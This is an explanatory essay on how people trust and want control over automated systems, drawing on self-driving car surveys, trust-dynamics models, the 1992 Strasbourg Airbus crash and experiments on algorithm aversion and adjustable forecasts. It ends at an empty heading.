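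None of these experiments involved physical danger, and the amounts of money were small. Someone who gives up a dollar to rely on her own quiz answer might not accept a higher chance of dying to stay in control. But a machine that could kill her might also arouse more dread, in Slovic's sense, than a quiz partner, which would make her more eager to keep control.

### How safe a self-driving car has to be

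In principle, the same calculation applies to cars. If Keller would crash less often in a self-driving car than when driving herself, she gives up some safety by refusing it. She might refuse because she values control, because she thinks she drives better than she does, or because she doesn't believe the claims about the car.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in one. In the first survey, 1,745 people chose a number for X in the statement that they would ride with a car that drove at least "X% more safely than the average human". The researchers explained that a car 50% safer would avoid half the accidents that average drivers have. Half of the respondents answered the same question about a human driver for a ride-hailing company.

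Only 11% of people surveyed said they would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Yet researchers at the RAND Corporation had estimated that introducing such cars, instead of waiting for nearly perfect ones, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

People who thought they were safer drivers demanded safer cars, and most thought they were very safe. The median respondent believed that if everyone drove as they did, 66% of accidents would disappear. This figure is a little too high because the scale didn't let people rate themselves below average. In a second survey of 896 people, which allowed below-average ratings, the median respondent still claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

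A third study, of 1,925 people recruited online in May 2018, tested whether this self-regard was the reason for the high demands. The researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers, and everyone then rated their own driving and the safety they would require. The averages, as percentiles of American drivers, were:

| What participants rated | Average percentile |
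|---|---|
| Their own safety, if not told about the bias | 73 |
| Their own safety, if told about the bias | 61 |
| Safety required of a human driver | 68 |
| Safety required of a self-driving car | 79 |

Across both halves, people placed themselves at about the 67th percentile for safety. So on average they wanted a human driver to be about as safe as they thought they were, and a self-driving car to be about 12 points safer. The difference between the safety levels they wanted from the human driver and the car was medium-sized (*d* of about 0.5).

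Learning about the bias made people less demanding of human drivers but had no significant effect on what they required of self-driving cars. This counts against the idea that people reject self-driving cars because they overestimate their own driving. The link in the surveys may have another cause, such as a general concern with safety that leads careful drivers to ask more of every vehicle.

The studies don't measure how much people value control itself. A passenger in a taxi doesn't control the car either, so giving up the wheel can't explain the gap between a human driver and a machine. Weaker kinds of influence, such as being able to ask the driver to slow down, could explain it, but Shariff and colleagues did not test this. To isolate the value of control, researchers would have to compare two self-driving cars with the same crash rate, only one of which lets the passenger take over.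 They would also have to tell people that taking over would not make the car any safer, because people might otherwise want the controls for safety.

The answers were also hypothetical. In 2018 few people had been in a self-driving car, and the third study took place two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association surveys in which the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. By early 2025 it had fallen to about 61%. People's safety requirements may have fallen too, especially among those who now use driverless taxis. Anecdotes suggest that nervous passengers relax quickly and may even begin to trust the car too much. Whom people blame when a self-driving car crashes may also affect how safe they require it to be.

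### Control over AI in everyday life

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 5,000 US adults about AI in general in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. When Pew asked how much control they thought they had over *whether* AI was used in their lives, 59% answered "not too much" or "none". Pew also asked whether they would like more control over *how* AI was used in their lives or were comfortable with the amount they had, and 55% chose more control. In a second Pew survey in June 2025, about six in ten wanted more control.

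Pew asked AI experts the same questions. Fewer of them felt that they had little or no control (46%), but they were just as likely as the public to want more (57%). This suggests that a lack of understanding of the technology isn't the only reason people want control.

The answers don't show a control premium, because respondents didn't have to give up anything for more control. Some may have been thinking of a switch to turn off AI features on their phones, and others of a say in whether an employer or a hospital can use AI to make decisions about them. A pollster could get closer to measuring a premium by naming one use and a trade-off, such as asking whether people would wait an extra week for a medical result to have a doctor read the scan instead of an equally accurate AI system. Even then, people who chose the doctor would be choosing a human over a machine, and would have no more control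 over the diagnosis.

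## What happens to trust when people cannot see what a machine is doing?

A patient might wait an extra week for a doctor to read a scan because he feels that he knows roughly how a doctor reaches a diagnosis but has no idea how an AI system does. He may not be trying to keep control of the diagnosis. People see only what goes into many of the machines they use and what comes out, and have to decide how far to trust what happens in between.

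### How trust develops

In the 1980s the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust machines much as they come to trust each other. She drew on a theory of romantic relationships in which trust begins when people can predict a partner's behaviour, grows into a belief that the partner is dependable, and ends in faith. On this view, a plant operator first notices that a pump holds its setting, then concludes that it is a good pump, and finally relies on it in conditions she has never seen. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, also traces the idea of calibrated trust to Muir's early work.

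In experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996, people ran a simulated plant, and the stages did not appear in that order; faith came first. Lee and See point out that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had much experience of how it performed. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. The order probably depends on what people learn first.

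Muir and Moray also found that operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

### The pasteurisation plant

In 1992 Lee and Moray published an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. A pump responded wrongly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

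Lee and Moray used an equation to describe how trust changed from one trial to the next. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives it as:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number and a(t) is random variation. Trust depends on how well the plant is running and whether there is a fault, both now and on the previous trial, and on how much trust the operator had before. If φ₁ were 0.8 and φ₃ were zero, for example, 80% of a fault's effect would remain after one trial, 64% after two and about 33% after five. The operator's trust therefore takes time to recover, even if the pump immediately works perfectly again.

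In later experiments, operators also rated their confidence in running the plant by hand. Whether they used the automation depended on their trust in it minus that self-confidence. An operator who rates her trust in the pump at 6 and her confidence in herself at 4 will tend to leave it on automatic, while a colleague whose ratings are 8 and 9 will tend to take over, even though he trusts the pump more. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general leanings accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers. Some of that accuracy may come from habit, because people tend to repeat what they did on the last trial.

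The same comparison helps explain a result that Lee and See describe, in which errors by a car navigation system reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See also cite a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

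### A fault, a drop and a slow recovery

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simpler rule. A person keeps two running scores, α for successes and β for failures, and her expected trust on a scale from 0 to 1 is

trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. In one illustration, Guo and Yang use 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose that Maria Keller has no opinion of her car's automatic braking when she buys it, so both scores start at 50. The system then brakes correctly ten times and misses an obstacle on the eleventh:

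| What has happened | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 250 | 50 | 0.83 |
| One failure | 250 | 100 | 0.71 |
| One more success | 270 | 100 | 0.73 |
| Five successes since the failure | 350 | 100 | 0.78 |
| Thirteen successes since the failure | 510 | 100 | 0.84 |

It takes 13 successes to make up for one failure. If the system had never failed, those 23 successes would have raised her trust to 0.91. A second failure at the end of the table would lower her trust by about 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the first, because she has more experience to weigh against it. In Lee and Moray's equation, however, a fault reduces trust by the same amount no matter how long the operator has used the machine.

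Some of the stronger reaction to failures is reasonable, although researchers often describe it as a bias. Even if Keller gave successes and failures equal weights of 20, her trust after the first ten successes would rise by only 1 point with another success but fall by 5 with a failure, because a failure is more informative when a machine usually works. The bias is any extra weight that people give to failures, which Guo and Yang report most people do. The size of that extra weight is less clear. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) estimated weights of 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, a difference of only 20%.

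The weights affect how closely trust matches reliability in the long run. Under Guo and Yang's rule, trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.90 if successes and failures have equal weight. It settles at 0.78 with weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, and at 0.88 with weights of 3.79 and 4.54. A trust rating is not necessarily an estimate of reliability, and a person may reasonably rate the machine lower because one missed pedestrian matters more than one well-timed stop.

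Guo and Yang tested the rule on 39 people who had watched for threats with the help of four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its predictions of their trust were typically off by about 7 points out of 100. That average covers different kinds of people, whom Guo and Yang call Bayesian decision makers (whose trust settles down), oscillators (whose trust keeps swinging) and disbelievers (whose trust stays low).

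The rule also counts every failure equally, but people don't. Yang and colleagues showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them in 40 trials which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. A correct recommendation increased their trust more when their own first answer had been wrong. This is sensible, because an aid is most useful to people who would otherwise have made a mistake. A wrong recommendation reduced their trust more when their final answer was also wrong. This is harder to defend, because the aid has made the same error whether or not the person follows it.

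### Out of sight

Participants in these experiments could tell when the machine had failed, but people outside the laboratory often can't. Lee and See note that an operator who switches a faulty pump to manual cannot see whether its automatic controller would now work. Her trust may never recover, even if an engineer repairs the controller the next day. She can check an alarm without relying on it, by comparing it with what she sees.

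People who trust a machine check it less, so they can miss some of its failures and trust it even more. In studies that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor automation noticed almost every failure, but people who also had other tasks missed many. Experienced pilots did no better. Doing the monitored task by hand for ten minutes made people substantially better at noticing later failures.

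An operator who notices a failure may then have to take over. Bainbridge (1983) points out that when this happens, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Someone who has spent months watching a machine work has had little practice, and may also have lost the cues she once used. Lee and See quote a boiler operator from a study of computerised factories who used to judge the boiler by its noises and the colour of its fire, and felt uneasy working away from them.

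Whether people can predict a fault matters as much as its size. In two of the experiments Lee and See discuss, a small fault with unpredictable results harmed trust more than a large constant error. Operators can learn to work around a constant error. If Keller knows that her car always brakes late at one junction, she can brake there herself and still trust it elsewhere. But if it brakes late about once a month for no apparent reason, she has to watch it all the time.

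Lee and See identify three bases for trust in a machine, which are its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers intended). People who cannot see the process have to infer it from the performance or the purpose, and a fault they can't explain weakens that inference. In Lee and Moray's plant study, faults affected ratings of the process more than ratings of performance or purpose, so operators seem to have taken a fault as a sign that something was wrong with how the machine worked.

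### Mode confusion and the Strasbourg crash

An *automation surprise* occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect. One common cause is *mode confusion*, in which the operator thinks the machine is in one mode when it is in another. A harmless example is typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on, which produces the wrong password even though every key works as it should.

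On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The pilots had changed their planned approach late, and a controller was guiding them by radar. They were supposed to descend at 3.3 degrees, which at normal approach speed means losing about 800 feet a minute. Instead, the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) examines how this could have happened.

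The autopilot panel had a single knob that set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. The display showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as 3.3, but it abbreviated vertical speeds to two digits, so 3,300 feet a minute appeared as 33. The numbers were three times as large as the label that showed the mode. The button for changing modes was some distance from the knob, and an identical button right beside the knob switched the altitude display to metres.

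The investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but they considered two explanations "quite probable". One is that the crew thought they had selected the angle mode but had forgotten to change modes or pressed the wrong button. The other is that they meant to stay in the vertical speed mode but set 33 because 3.3 was the number in the captain's briefing. Only the first is mode confusion, because in the second the crew knew the mode but misread the number. The investigators considered a technical fault in the panel "not very probable".

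The two descents differ more than one would guess from the two numbers. At 3.3 degrees, an aircraft loses about 350 feet for every nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) it flies. By the time the Airbus crashed, it was descending at about 11 degrees, or about 1,180 feet per nautical mile. It had started down from 5,000 feet just under a minute earlier. According to the report's chapter *Facts Established by the Investigation*, it hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, after descending for about three nautical miles. On the intended path, it would have been at about 3,950 feet at that point and passed more than 1,200 feet above the summit.

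The pilots had several chances to notice. For about the last 40 seconds, the vertical speed indicator was at the end of its scale and had turned amber. The aircraft was also speeding up, and 28 seconds before impact the captain extended the airbrakes to slow it without asking why it was going so fast. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. A ground proximity alarm might have alerted them, but the aircraft didn't have one.

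The captain apparently trusted the A320's basic autopilot modes, which resembled those on older aircraft, more than he trusted the aircraft as a whole. He had put off moving to the A320 for as long as he could. Only seven weeks earlier, another A320 he was flying had begun to descend at 5,000 feet a minute, and nobody had been able to tell him why. But the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators thought it likely that he had almost total confidence that the autopilot would do what he had asked, or "what he thought it had been asked to do".

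If either of their preferred explanations is right, his confidence in the autopilot's reliability was justified, because it carried out its instructions exactly. But he did not have an accurate idea of what those instructions were. Someone can trust a machine exactly as much as its reliability warrants and still be badly wrong about what it is doing.

The panel in front of him also showed the mode and the setting, but in a form that was easy to misread. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a more basic problem, because their manuals did not describe the system that could push the nose down.

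### Giving a machine a mind

People who can't work out what a machine is doing sometimes talk about it as if it had intentions. In 2010 the psychologist Adam Waytz and his colleagues tested whether people do this to make sense of the machine. In their first study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires. Frustration could explain that result, but people also attributed more of a mind to gadgets that the researchers described as unpredictable, and to nonhuman agents generally when they had more to gain from predicting them.

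Thinking of something in human terms also made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. This resembles compensatory control theory, in which people who feel less control look for order elsewhere. The study is also a more direct test than most of the experiments on culprits, because the researchers measured what people got out of the belief. People felt they understood the machine, but that feeling might not help them predict it any better. In *Sentient AI in robots and agents*, Chella (2026) lists the desire to understand and control uncertain agents as one of three influences on the tendency to think of things in human terms. The other two are people's ready knowledge of what humans are like and their wish for company.

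Seeing human qualities in a machine can affect how much people trust it, even when it works well. In a driving simulator experiment that Waytz and colleagues published in 2014, people trusted an automated car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, even though these features did not change how it drove.

### Does an explanation help?

If people distrust machines because they can't see how they work, explanations should make people more willing to use them. In 2003 the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues tested this by asking participants to decide, with help from an automated detector, whether a camouflaged soldier was hiding in pictures of countryside. Participants trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. An explanation prevented this distrust. Participants who learned that the detector responded to humanlike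 shapes, and could therefore mistake a shadow for a soldier, trusted and relied on it more.

People trusted the detector even when it did not deserve their trust. The explanation they were given covered why errors occurred but not how often, and it seems to have made the errors feel excusable.

More information does not always increase trust. In 2016 René Kizilcec reported an experiment with 103 students in an online course. The students graded each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for biased graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read how the adjustment worked, and some saw both that explanation and the original grades from their classmates. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Seeing the original grades as well removed that benefit. The amount of information made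 little difference to students who got roughly the grade they expected.

Kizilcec interprets the result to mean that too much information erodes trust. But the content of the information may have mattered more than the amount, since disappointed students who saw the original grades could object to a particular one. Each group had only about 34 students, and only some of them were disappointed, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

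A doctor's reasoning is also hard to see, although both studies assume that the problem is an algorithm's secrecy. The marketing researchers Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge (2021) asked people to rate how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin for cancer, then to explain the process and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, and they fell further for doctors than for algorithms. People had overestimated how well they understood a doctor's decision, probably because they imagined making it themselves.

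In further experiments, this false sense of understanding made people more reluctant to use an algorithm than a doctor. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked reduced the difference. The researchers also tested explanations in Google advertisements for a skin cancer app, which more than 14,000 people saw, and the explanations increased interest in the app. A patient may therefore prefer a doctor to read his scan because he knows he doesn't understand how the algorithm reads it and wrongly believes he understands how the doctor does.

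### Seeing compared with changing

One recent experiment tested the effect of seeing inside a machine separately from the effect of influencing it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to use the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles a city's residents would rent in a given hour. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accurate predictions. Everyone learned that a computer model doing the same task was off by an average of 80 bicycles.

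Half of the participants also saw how the model worked. The model added up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so simple graphs could show all of its logic. These participants could see, for instance, how much a rise in temperature added to the expected number of rentals.

Before making 20 predictions, 180 of the participants chose whether to use the model or rely entirely on themselves. Of those who had seen the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. Being able to adjust the model's predictions had a larger effect. Of the participants who could change them by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept them unchanged.

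The small difference for transparency could easily be due to chance. But the experiment doesn't show that transparency is useless, because its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. For adjustment, the range is a rise of about 9 to 37 points. The ranges overlap, so the evidence that adjustment matters more than transparency is only suggestive. Bohlen and colleagues also don't know how closely people looked at the graphs, which they saw before knowing they would have to choose.

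A 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies by Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with AI predictions and explanations than with no help, but not better than with the predictions alone. So people tend to trust explainable systems more, but on this evidence explanations don't reliably help them use the systems well.

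### Raising trust and calibrating it

Trust can rise without becoming better calibrated. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a user accepts 70% of each kind, or 56 right ones and 14 wrong ones. An explanation then makes her more trusting in general, and she accepts 90% of each kind, or 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. This may be an improvement, depending on how serious the mistakes are and what she would have done on her own, but she is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A more useful explanation might lead her to accept 76 of the right ones and only 5 of the wrong ones.

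Seeing how a machine works can make its errors harder to catch. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates, but they were not significantly more likely to follow them and were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people.

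Information about *when* a machine is likely to fail seems more promising. In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulated automated car on a snowy road and showed some of them the car's confidence level in its ability to keep driving. These drivers took over faster when they needed to, even though they trusted the car less than the others did. A manufacturer that measured only trust would therefore have counted the display as a failure. The drivers with the display also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they knew when it was safe.

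The display did not show how the car worked. Keller could learn everything about how her car's software classifies objects and still not know that it was struggling at that moment. At Strasbourg, too, the pilots needed to notice that they were descending four times too fast, which did not require an explanation of the autopilot's computations.

### When the makers can see only part of it

Bohlen and colleagues could show people everything about their model because it was simple. Nobody can do the same for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Its developers can inspect every number inside it, but they can only partly explain how those numbers produce an answer. Researchers in *interpretability* try to identify what the model's internal activity represents, and they test their interpretations by changing that activity.

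Chella describes recent experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal activity and checked whether its reports about its own state changed to match. They sometimes did, but not reliably, and the results depended on the context. In other experiments, changing a model's internal representations of emotion concepts affected its preferences and other behaviour. These experiments are better evidence of what happens inside a model than its statements in conversation, although Chella stresses that they don't show that it feels anything. They also fall well short of a complete explanation.

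Unlike the other machines, a chatbot will give a fluent, first-person explanation of its answer when a user asks for one. Chella cites the argument that conversation alone can't show whether such an explanation comes from genuine introspection or is invented. The user may still feel that she understands the system, as people did after the brief explanations in the skin cancer study. She may also find it easier to think of the chatbot as having a mind, and Waytz's results suggest that this alone could make it seem more predictable.

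It is harder to guess how people would react to learning that even the developers only partly understand the system. They might trust it less, or they might not mind, since few of them know how their car's brakes work either. To test whether this knowledge reduces trust, an experimenter could give everyone the same assistant and tell only some of them how limited the developers' understanding is. Another group could receive a warning whenever the assistant's internal activity resembled activity that had preceded past errors. This would show whether a partial view of the system's internal activity can help people reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones.

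## Do people avoid algorithms as such, or the loss of control?

In the bicycle experiment, more people used a computer model when they could adjust its predictions. This suggests that algorithm aversion is partly a reluctance to give up control. But a lack of perceived control is only one of five possible causes that Burton and colleagues identified in a 2020 review, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). The others are false expectations, a lack of incentives, and two kinds of mismatch between how people and algorithms reason. In most of the experiments, "algorithm" means any fixed procedure that turns data into a forecast, often a simple statistical model.

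### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested one explanation, that people who see an algorithm make mistakes lose confidence in it more quickly than they would in a person. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read facts about real applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how successful each one had been compared with the other students. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

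Before any money was at stake, one group made forecasts for 15 applicants and learned the true result after each. Another group watched the model make forecasts for 15 applicants. A third group did both, so they could compare their own errors with the model's. A control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and would have earned $1.78, while people's own were off by 27 and would have earned $1.38.

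Most people who had not seen the model's results chose the model over themselves, but most who had seen them chose themselves. Among people who saw both sets of forecasts, the share choosing the model was about 40 percentage points lower, based on the statistical test that Dietvorst and colleagues report. It was about 33 points lower even among people who had watched the model beat them. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

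In another task, online participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. A perfect forecast earned $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents. The model's errors were about half as large as people's (4.5 ranks compared with 8.9 in one experiment). Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, but only by about 13 to 15 percentage points in two experiments with 410 and 1,036 people. The model's larger advantage may have made its mistakes easier to accept, although the participants also differed from those in the first experiment.

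Some of the lost confidence was reasonable, because people had expected too much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and people who had watched it expected 15, but it got only 6 right. People also overestimated themselves, expecting 17 exact ranks without practice and 8 with it, when the true figure was about 2. Experience roughly halved both expectations, but only seeing the model's mistakes changed which forecaster people chose.

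A desire for control could explain this difference. A person who makes her own forecasts can try to do better next time, but she cannot change the model. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to bet on the human, as we would expect if some of them valued deciding for themselves.

However, one of the experiments removed this advantage by having its 354 participants choose between the model and the forecasts of a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment, so they had no control either way. Seeing the model's results still lowered the share who chose it by roughly 23 percentage points. A wish to decide for oneself can't explain that fall, but it may help explain why the fall was smaller than in the first experiment and why more people chose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. People's confidence in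 their own ability could also help explain these differences.

People's confidence in their own forecasts affects whether they choose a model instead. In an experiment with 206 people, some earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to meet a stricter standard. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67) and less likely to choose the model, although they had no more control than the others and about the same confidence in the model.

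### Letting people change the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, then tested whether people would accept a flawed model if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them up to $5 for accurate forecasts. Everyone learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

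Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept all of its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts completely, 73% did.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest permitted adjustment | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
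|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Almost as many people chose to use the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though 2 percentiles can't do much about an average error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over a forecast but care little about how much. If they are right, the wish for control is easy to satisfy.

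People may also not have noticed how small the adjustment was. Each participant saw only one limit and might have cared more about its size if they had compared several. Dietvorst and colleagues also inferred the wish for control from people's choices. They asked about satisfaction and confidence, but not about how much control people felt they had.

### What an adjustment costs

Suppose the model predicts that a student ranked at the 62nd percentile, and a participant thinks the student ranked at the 80th. She moves the forecast as far towards her own estimate as the rules allow. Whether this helps depends on how the student really did:

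| Rule | Her forecast | Error if the truth is 55 | Error if the truth is 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model unchanged | 62 | 7 | 13 |
| Adjust by up to 2 | 64 | 9 | 11 |
| Adjust by up to 5 | 67 | 12 | 8 |
| Adjust by up to 10 | 72 | 17 | 3 |
| Use her own estimate | 80 | 25 | 5 |

An adjustment in the wrong direction adds its full size to the model's error. An adjustment in the right direction helps unless it is at least twice as large as the model's error. Someone who can move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can therefore never do more than 2 percentiles worse than the model.

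In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles, 18.2 for those who used it unchanged, 20.3 for those who could change it freely, and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. Compared with using the model unchanged, limited adjustment did not detectably increase error, and unlimited adjustment increased it by about 2 percentiles.

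These people had chosen their own methods, so the groups may have differed in skill. The first round avoids this problem because the researchers assigned methods at random. People who could change the model freely again did significantly worse than those who had to use it unchanged. People who could make only limited adjustments did slightly worse than those who used it unchanged, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

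A rough calculation shows why even harmful adjustments can be worth allowing. If 47% of people use a fixed model with an error of 18.2, and the rest rely on themselves with an error of 24.5, the average error is 21.5. If 68% use the model because they can change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles, and all of them make every forecast worse by the full 2, the average error is 21.6, almost the same. If their adjustments do no harm on balance, the average error falls to 20.2.

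This calculation assumes that people have no useful information that the model lacks. But a manager may know that a factory has just burned down, and shouldn't then have to keep a forecast within 2% of last year's sales. An earlier version of the paper describes research in which experts at supply-chain companies improved an algorithm's forecasts by making large adjustments, but not by making small ones.

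The earlier version also includes an experiment in which 1,040 people forecast airline passengers. The share choosing the model rose from 47% when its forecasts were fixed to 75% when people could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks, and to 77% when they could overrule ten forecasts by any amount. But the people who could overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate than those offered the fixed model, because some changed the forecasts so much that they cancelled the benefit of more people using the model.

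### Does the effect last after people see errors?

In the first two experiments on adjustment, people chose the model before they had seen any results. In the third, they chose a method after completing a first round and learning how large its errors had been. More than 80% of people in every group still used the model in some way, and most of them combined its forecasts with their own judgement.

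People who had been able to adjust the model were also more willing to rely on it completely afterwards. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had to use it unchanged in the first. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the method may improve people's opinion of the model. However, the people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no evidence of how difficult the task was or how badly they might do.

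In the earlier version of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues also reported that people who could adjust the model were more forgiving of its errors. Only those forced to use it unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning the results. Dietvorst and colleagues dropped this conclusion from the published version because people had also just learned about two other forecasting methods and may have been comparing their own method with those.

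### Is it about algorithms at all?

If people avoid an algorithm because they don't want to give up control, they should also be reluctant to depend on another person. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this with 2,014 people, who chose between their own forecasts and those of either an algorithm or another participant. In both cases, they learned that the other forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

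When people could not change the forecasts, 46% chose the algorithm's forecasts over their own, but only 21% chose the other person's. When they could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the shares rose to 69% and 41%. Being able to adjust the forecasts increased use of the algorithm by 23 percentage points and use of the person by 20, about the same amount.

People were more than twice as willing to depend on a fixed algorithm as on a fixed human adviser. This is the strongest evidence here that much of what looks like algorithm aversion is reluctance to hand over a decision to anyone. However, the adviser was an ordinary participant, and people might have been more willing to depend on an expert.

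When people choose between making a decision themselves and leaving it to an algorithm, the options differ in several ways at once. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes algorithmic decision-making as, by definition, an exchange in which a person gives up control to get the best outcome. In 2023, the same researchers tried to separate the parts of that exchange in three preregistered experiments with 1,192 people. They varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, how much the person stood to benefit, and whether the person kept control. They found little evidence that people reject algorithms by default. The expected benefit and the ability to control the decision mattered more.

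### Other kinds of control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compares two ways of giving people control over an algorithm's forecast. Outcome control lets people modify the prediction, and process control lets them choose the type of algorithm or the information that goes into it.

One study partly confirmed that outcome control reduces aversion to algorithms, though the earlier findings were hard to reproduce. Process control reduced aversion when people could choose the type of algorithm, but not when they could change the inputs. Combining outcome and process control reduced aversion no more than either did alone.

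These results don't fit well with the idea that any added control makes an algorithm more acceptable, because changing the inputs is also a kind of control. Perhaps people could not tell what difference the inputs made, or perhaps choosing the algorithm helped because people thought they were choosing a better one. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites evidence that people who choose between forecasting models are often good at avoiding the worst, even if they don't find the best. It also cites evidence that letting people choose the model can make them more satisfied and reduce later adjustments.

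The bicycle experiment by Bohlen and colleagues reproduced the effect of adjustment more clearly, and participants were also more accurate when they could adjust the model. Those who could use only a fixed model or their own judgement were off by an average of 128 bicycles an hour. The average error fell to 110 when participants could adjust the model by up to 50 bicycles, and to 100 when they could change it by any amount. The model alone was off by about 80 on average.

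Unlike in the student forecasts, people with unlimited freedom were no less accurate than those with limited freedom. But everyone with unlimited freedom saw the model's predictions, while the other groups saw them only if they chose the model. Seeing the predictions could explain much of the improvement. Of the 280 participants, 68 did better than the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions.

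Adjustment does not always improve accuracy. Bohlen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova, which found that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate.

### When control falls and trust rises

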